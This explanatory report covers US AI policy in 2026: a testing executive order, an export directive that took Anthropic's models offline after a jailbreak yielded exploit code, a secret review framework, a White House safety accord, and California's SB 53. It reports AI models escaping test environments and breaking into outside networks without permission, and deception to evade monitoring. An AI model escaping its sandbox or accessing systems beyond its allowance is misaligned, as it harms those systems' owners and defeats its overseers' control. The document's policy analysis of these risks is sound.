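White House officials met Anthropic's Dario Amodei that month. In late April they also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for reviewing models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models, but not the power to block their release. The White House cyber office was separately planning to have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

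Anthropic has given the most specific account of its own part. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, it wrote that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed their approach. That puts the start at around 21 April. The company dealt with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it because he did not like "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) that David Sacks, the former AI czar, and other technology leaders had reportedly called Trump. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).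 On 2 June, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

This is better evidence of industry influence than anything in the AI Action Plan, because the draft can be compared with the signed order. It is still incomplete, because the calls are known only from press reports and Trump had his own reason to shorten the review. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) noted that he feared the policy could dull America's technological edge.

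### What the order of 2 June provides

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency.

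A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability passes a threshold on the classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Under Biden's order a company could work out for itself whether it had used more than 10^26 computing operations, but under Trump's it has to ask whether its model is covered. Trump's test measures the ability that worries officials, so it could catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless that model also passed the hacking threshold.

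Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access to the model.

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to the other trusted partners, though PBS and others described them as a review before public release. If the partners then use the model for a few weeks before everyone else, the public could wait well over a month.

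The order classifies only the benchmarking, and nothing in section 3 requires officials to keep the framework itself from the public. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and any access to a model is subject to protections for the company's secrets and intellectual property.

Participation is voluntary. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". By its own terms, section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit to release a model. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give departments. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export law against a model, and it did so ten days later.

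The order also does not say what happens if a test finds something dangerous. Jain, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had asked in May whether the government would then try to block the model's release or insist on fixes, CIO Dive reported.

Anthropic praised the order as an important step. OpenAI had wanted testing to stay voluntary a year earlier, but now wanted to go further than the order. It published a strategy paper calling for mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

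### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

OpenAI wanted CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to run the mandatory tests. CAISI already tested models by agreement. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute.

Under the agreements, developers give CAISI versions of their models before release. CAISI's researchers test the models for dangers in cybersecurity and biology, and for what they can do autonomously, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. The tests cover more kinds of danger than the June order does, but the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot order a developer to delay a model because of a bad result.

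Trump's order does not mention CAISI. It gives the central decision to the NSA, and the Commerce Department is only one of those consulted, through the director of CAISI's parent institute. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its reviews while they put the order into effect.

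Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave the instruction and cited national security, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. The pause stopped reports that explain how to get a model to write an attack, which would be risky to publish, but also reports that give only the model's score and the kinds of test, which would be much less risky.

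### The directive that took two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it for defensive work.

On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

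The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With certain prompts, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It later tested other models, including some much weaker ones of its own, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI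 models*.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests are evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and they are specific enough to take seriously, although the company had a great deal of money at stake. The official was complaining about how Anthropic behaved when it heard of the problem, which the tests don't cover. The department did not detail its security concern in its letter.

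### The legal power behind the directive

The Supreme Court had ruled against Truman in 1952 because he had no statute behind him. The Commerce Department did have one, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it is doubtful that the act stretches this far. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions:

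- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

The second provision lets the department send a single company a confidential letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The duty applies to the company from then on, without a published rule or public comment.

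The main legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A person in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and the law firm Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that power. The firm also found no precedent for applying the military intelligence rule, which names particular countries, to all foreigners.

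The department's best reply relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If access lets a rival rebuild the technology, then giving access arguably hands the technology over. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though an engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The government has a stronger case when foreign employees work directly with the model's weights.

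Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The department withdrew the directive's controls a week later.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 26 June allowing it to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and crediting it with "significant progress". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

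In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extraordinarily strong. Because CAISI's public reports are on hold, outsiders have had to rely on Anthropic's account.

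In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reported. Anthropic published its own list of commitments the same day. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

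Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic had been doing for almost two years. The commitments resemble the voluntary ones of 2023, but Anthropic's bargaining position was different because a binding rule was keeping its two newest models off the market during the negotiations in June 2026. A company that refused to sign in 2023 risked some bad publicity.

### The request to OpenAI

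OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reports that Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case.

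OpenAI agreed but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI still called the step the best route to a wide release within weeks.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed a licence requirement | Made a request |
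| Legal power cited | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | None in public |
| Start | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, at launch |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first; selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | A small group of partners whose names OpenAI gave to the government |
| End | Controls withdrawn on 30 June, after 18 days | Early July, after roughly two weeks |

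OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, and legally it was, since OpenAI would have broken no rule by refusing the request. But the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had shown that the department could restrict a company within hours. OpenAI could reasonably expect that refusing might bring a similar letter, even if no official said so. The two restrictions lasted about equally long, and customers waiting for access would have noticed little difference between them.

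### The framework and the meeting of 4 August

The 60 days allowed by the June order ran out on 1 August. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the testing framework in late July and sent edits, according to Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026), which cites Politico. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. Neither the draft nor the edits are public, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies changed.

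On 3 August an official announced that the framework had been finished on time. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day White House staff held closed, staff-level meetings to explain the framework to companies. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were among those invited. The subject of these meetings mattered more to AI safety than anything company executives had said on camera in 2025.

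Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials told the companies they were considering including these models too, Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026).

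The exemption is awkward on security grounds because testing before release matters more for open models. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Many of the strongest open models, however, come from Chinese developers, who are unlikely to volunteer for a review by the NSA.

The White House planned to give details only to participating companies. People in the industry feared that firms officials had not briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the scheme, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, which had no direct comment from those firms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that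 the public would not learn the criteria, the participating companies or the identity of the trusted partners.

A trusted partner can also gain a commercial advantage by getting a new model weeks before its competitors. Critics therefore warned that Washington might be quietly choosing who gets a head start, as Nolan wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

### What has come out since

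Officials had told companies in August to expect a public event about the framework later that month. By 3 September federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the lack of disclosure, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished a week later.

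On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there was still no public definition of a covered model or criteria for trusted partners. It also criticised the role of the NSA director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, with the government keeping the final decision. These centres have the staff and security clearances for classified work and do not depend on developers for money.

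No one appears to have publicly named a model that has completed a review under the finished framework. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out before the framework existed, so the government's dealings over them were not reviews under it. A company may have used the framework since August without disclosing it, and the confidentiality rules might require that silence. Either way, outsiders cannot yet judge whether the reviews find real dangers or how long they take.

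### Five senators and the case for speed and secrecy

On the day the White House announced that the framework was complete, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers in June, but complained that nobody could tell in advance what would lead to a restriction, or how a company could get one lifted.

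In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to, and the senators wrote that the government could not be "passive" about such abilities. A Republican senator, Jim Banks, also wrote to the treasury secretary that week about oversight of unreleased models, in a letter his office described in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

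The senators asked nine sets of questions and wanted answers within 30 days. Several concerned fair procedure: what notice a company gets, whether it can offer technical evidence, and how it can appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials have to request changes to a model, formally or informally, while the company faces an export control, and how officials record those requests. That question is closely relevant to Anthropic's new filter, which the company developed with the government while the June directive was in force.

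They also argued that sudden restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic directive, but this is thin evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that the administration's "helter-skelter approach" made the problem worse.

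The administration has said little in defence of keeping the framework secret, and did not answer when Semafor asked why. Its other decisions suggest a security argument. According to TechSpot, officials believed that a staggered release of GPT-5.6 would let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments got the model. A published benchmark would also show attackers what the government can and can't detect. Developers could tune a model to score just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall below the export limits.

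These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. But companies may also not know how long a review takes, who qualifies as a trusted partner or where to appeal, and the government could publish all of that without helping a hacker.

The case for speed is stronger. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 offline on the day it sent its letter, and if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, waiting for Congress would have been unreasonable. The senators also wanted the government to be able to act quickly against genuine risks. But a statute can allow emergency orders and still require reasons, a time limit and an appeal. Anthropic asked for something similar on the evening its models went offline, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

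Partly in response to the companies' complaints, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator in which the industry would have a significant say, Bloomberg reported. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. In early August, it was unclear whether the regulator would be part of the June order's testing scheme or separate from it.

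## The September 2026 White House accord on AI safety

The testing framework of August 2026 dealt mainly with models that could help human hackers. That summer, AI companies also disclosed that their own models had got into outside systems during tests. Meta reported an incident by early August, soon after OpenAI did. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by 10 September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

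### The dispute before the lunch

In September Dario Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down. Kinnard (2026) reported in *'We can't stifle it'* that Elon Musk and Sam Altman also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. According to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026), Zuckerberg argued that every lab already had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace.

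The government side had largely decided against new rules. In mid-September Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX", and the week before the lunch he told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had announced a discussion of the companies' responsibility for safety and of "what role, if any, the government has to play". He wanted the companies to regulate themselves, and he ruled out a moratorium because he thought it would make the country lose its lead over China. The day before the lunch, he described the fears about AI as a Chinese psychological operation.

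Amodei dined with Trump two days before the lunch but had little prospect of persuading him to support a slowdown. Zuckerberg had more success with Trump. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, cites an unnamed source who said that Zuckerberg began thinking about a pact on 24 September, at the state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, cites press reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at that dinner and then drafted the text. Zuckerberg said only that the leaders had drafted a list of principles.

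The accord's wording fits the press reports. The signatories declare in the opening lines that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had been arguing, and they make no promise about the pace of development. If the reports are right, the head of a company covered by the agreement wrote the first draft, and the president signed the final version five days after the idea came up.

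### Who came and who signed

Trump put Huang on his right and Musk on his left, according to a seating chart he posted online. The other guests included Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Johnson also attended. Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. The announced subject was AI safety, and Anthropic, which does not appear on the guest list for the 2025 dinner, was represented this time.

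Six executives signed alongside Trump:

- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
- Greg Brockman for OpenAI
- Elon Musk for xAI (the White House later listed his company as SpaceX)
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the 2023 commitments and both were represented at the table.

Trump also said the executives had agreed to make data centres more welcome in local communities by giving more money to schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs. The commitments they signed do not include that promise, so the public has only his account of it.

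### One document with two names

Some reports call the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and others call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both names refer to the same document, since the date, the six companies, the four layers of control and the sentence on future laws all match.

No official seems to have explained why the agreement has two names. In webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the headline refers to an accord on super intelligence, while the article gives "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" as the title of the signed document. The first is probably the agreement's name and the second the heading on the document. In December the White House called the agreement "the Accord".

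The term "Super Intelligence" comes from an executive order Trump signed that day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. The order covers official usage across the federal government, and Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

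The change could cause confusion because federal documents now also use "superintelligence" for ordinary AI. Researchers generally use the word for a system that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task, and Masayoshi Son used it that way at the Stargate announcement.

### The four layers

The signed text has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Each company promised to set up four layers of "controls and audits". The first layer covers a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers want.

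| Layer | What each company promised | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | To monitor models during training and use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways" | Which tests to run, how often, and what result would stop a release |
| 2. Internal team | To empower a team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that problems get fixed | Whether the team can delay a release, and how independent it is of the staff who built the model |
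| 3. External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Who chooses and pays the outsider, what the outsider may see, and whether anyone publishes the findings |
| 4. Board committee | To designate an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that problems get fixed | What counts as independent, how quickly the company must fix a problem, and whether anyone outside hears about it |

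The most important gap is in the phrase "as intended", because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company gives each model the same 50 questions about biological weapons every month. An auditor could confirm that staff asked all 50 and recorded the answers, and the company would pass. The auditor would not have to judge whether 50 questions are enough to find the danger. A company that planned to ask 5,000 questions but skipped some might fail.

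The promise about hacking has a similar problem. It clearly applies to a model that escapes from a test and enters a stranger's network, but not to hacking that the developer wants, such as work for an intelligence agency. No developer can yet "ensure" that a model never hacks against the developer's wishes, so an auditor would need to know how many failures are acceptable.

An "auditor or evaluator" could also mean two different jobs, and under the accord a company needs only one of them. An auditor usually examines a company's procedures, while an evaluator tests the model itself. An auditor might therefore miss a dangerous model if the company's paperwork is excellent, and an evaluator might find the danger without learning why the company's own staff had missed it.

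The board committee may be the strongest layer, since directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model too soon. But shareholders elect the directors, so a founder who controls most of the votes can replace committee members who oppose him.

Detailed reports of the text mention no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, no duty to tell the government about a failed audit, and no procedure for leaving. A company could presumably withdraw by announcing it, or remain a signatory and do very little.

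The four layers closely resemble the way large American companies check their accounts. Managers run financial controls, an internal audit team tests them, an outside firm audits the books, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. The accord's signatories adopted this structure without the rules that support it in finance. Financial auditors compare the accounts with shared accounting standards, and shareholders can read the auditor's opinion. For listed companies, federal law makes the directors' committee responsible for hiring the auditor and subjects the auditor to inspection.

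### Regular meetings and future laws

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. They could use these meetings to set the standards that the four layers lack. If the six companies agreed on a minimum set of tests for biological risks, for example, auditors could check each company against it. But the companies are not required to invite critics or publish what they agree on. Rivals that set standards together also risk antitrust suits, and chatbot subscribers had already filed one over the industry's calls for a slowdown.

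The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they were committed to the controls and audits whether or not the law required them. This is a weak endorsement of legislation, with no date or proposal. Still, Trump signed it the same day he promised never to "stifle" the technology, and a member of Congress who wants to make audits compulsory can now quote a document that the president and six companies signed.

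### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Johnson described it to the same reporters as a statement of principles and of "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The descriptions are compatible, since a person can have a moral duty to keep a promise that no court will enforce, but only Johnson's accurately describes the accord's legal status.

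Trump also said the companies had a practical reason to comply. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, and he predicted that they would be "policing each other". A serious accident at one company could hurt the others by frightening customers or leading Congress to act. But the accord gives Google no right to inspect OpenAI's controls, so the companies would mostly learn of a rival's failure when the public did.

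Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start", although they had disagreed about slowing AI development. Zuckerberg said it was not "the only thing we will ever do". Amodei said that AI carried "very real risks" and that ways of addressing them were still under discussion, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They could have meant a start toward different things, with Zuckerberg wanting better audits by each company and Amodei wanting a common limit on the pace of development.

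David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump and no longer AI czar, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Sacks doesn't quite say that in the quoted words, but he credits Trump with a result and, unlike Zuckerberg and Amodei, doesn't suggest that more is to come.

### Can the companies police themselves?

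Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that reducing AI's harms would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers. He argues that a company gains from releasing a model early, while other people suffer much of the harm if it goes wrong. The accord does little to change this incentive, because a company that delays a release after a bad audit still falls behind rivals that don't delay theirs.

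The administration first replied that existing law covers the worst cases. Trump said that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that". Existing law works better against people who misuse AI to commit crimes than in cases where a model breaks into a system that nobody asked it to enter, because prosecutors in hacking cases normally have to prove that a person acted knowingly.

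Civil courts may be more useful. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Duball, citing Wired, reports that the plaintiffs do not accept the models' autonomy as a defense for OpenAI. Anthropic has warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If such lawsuits succeed, companies will have a financial reason to take audits seriously, whatever they signed at the White House.

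Trump also argued that models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to examine them. If he is right, the accord's third layer won't work either, because it relies on an outsider to examine them. But CAISI's researchers had already tested models from several signatories.

Johnson thought Congress was badly placed to write rules. He said progress in the technology and an "elusive" consensus had made the House AI task force's earlier 89-recommendation report obsolete. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute but a poor one against requiring audits, since Congress could let an agency update the tests. His concern about losing to China likewise applies much more to a moratorium than to publishing an auditor's conclusions.

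On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. That is a serious problem for the accord's second layer, because executives can ignore an internal team even when it does its job well. The fourth layer could help, since the team would report to directors as well as to executives. But OpenAI had acted on safety concerns in another case, halting the release of a new model the day before the lunch.

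### Who should choose the auditor?

Two days after the lunch, the Oversight Board joined the argument over how to design independent oversight by publishing an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Meta set up the board to review the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board therefore knows from experience how hard it is to be independent of a company that pays for its work, but it also has a stake in how oversight is designed.

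Under the accord, companies can hire auditors within weeks and give them access by contract, without waiting for Congress. But a company can also choose a lenient auditor or replace one whose findings it dislikes.

Under other proposals, such as OpenAI's call for mandatory CAISI tests and Bessent's proposed industry regulator, someone outside the company would do at least part of the checking. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed would be the most independent from developers, but they would need a wider remit to audit how a company runs its safety controls.

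The signatories could fix part of the problem themselves, without a statute. Each board committee could take over hiring and firing the auditor, as audit committees do for company accounts, and publish the auditor's conclusions and the reason for any change of firm. But a company could still decline, and the accord would give the others no way to object.

In November, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), written for EY, encouraged directors to oversee AI more actively. EY sells audits and risk advice, so it benefits if boards treat the accord as a serious obligation. The advice may still be sound, but it is not independent evidence that the accord is working.

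### The Super Intelligence Force

At the lunch, Trump said he would choose an AI czar within three or four days, and he roughly kept to that schedule. By 4 October he had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the audit system that the four layers resemble.

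The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibilities, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Counting from that day, the report is due around 12 February 2027.

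The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses of AI, and the control and accountability of models. Because the council falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the public may learn more about this study than about the task force's private meetings with companies.

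### The first deadlines

The September text contained no dates. Clayton, his three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios met the six companies on 3 December to set them, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The White House published the result on social media that evening.

| Deadline | What each company promised | Could an outsider check it? |
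|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process and timetable for technical safety controls | Yes, by reading the announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
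| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

The companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

The December wording is firmer than September's in one respect, because a company now promises to hire an external auditor and cannot rely on a government testing center alone. In September it could "partner with" an auditor or an evaluator, and might have argued that its existing work with CAISI was enough.

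Other parts of the promises are still loose. The companies set no date for finishing an audit. They will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so a first audit against those standards can hardly be finished before February. It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or one for each. The White House wrote only that companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet, in the statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

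The same meeting also covered recent discoveries by AI companies about weaknesses in cryptography. The White House said that officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that these did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The statement contains no evidence for that assessment.

As of 6 December, no signatory appears to have publicly named an auditor hired under the accord or announced a board committee formed for it. This was not yet a failure to comply, because the first deadline was still more than three weeks away. No new company appears to have signed, and the White House listed the same six participants in December. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the agreement a "nonbinding accord", and officials have not said what they would do if a company missed a deadline.

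## What AI safety statutes require: California, New York and the European Union

On 29 September 2025, exactly one year before the White House accord, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they have published. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) said the act would provide "commonsense guardrails" that protect the public and still encourage innovation. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union can impose much larger fines on the same companies.

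### Which companies and dangers SB 53 covers

California's law, reprinted in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biden used the same number in his 2023 executive order. The law also counts the computing used in any later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

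Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has a few duties too, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The law is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

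- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Lawful federal government activity does not count, nor does information that people can easily find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

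Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: someone gains access to a model's weights and a person dies or is injured as a result, a catastrophic risk causes harm, or a developer loses control of a model that then kills or injures someone. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

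Under these definitions, SB 53 would not require a developer to report the theft of its model's weights if nobody was hurt, even if the model was the most capable in the world.

### What developers must do

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Yearly review; changes published with reasons within 30 days | Everyone |
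| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the day of release | Everyone |
| Send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority |

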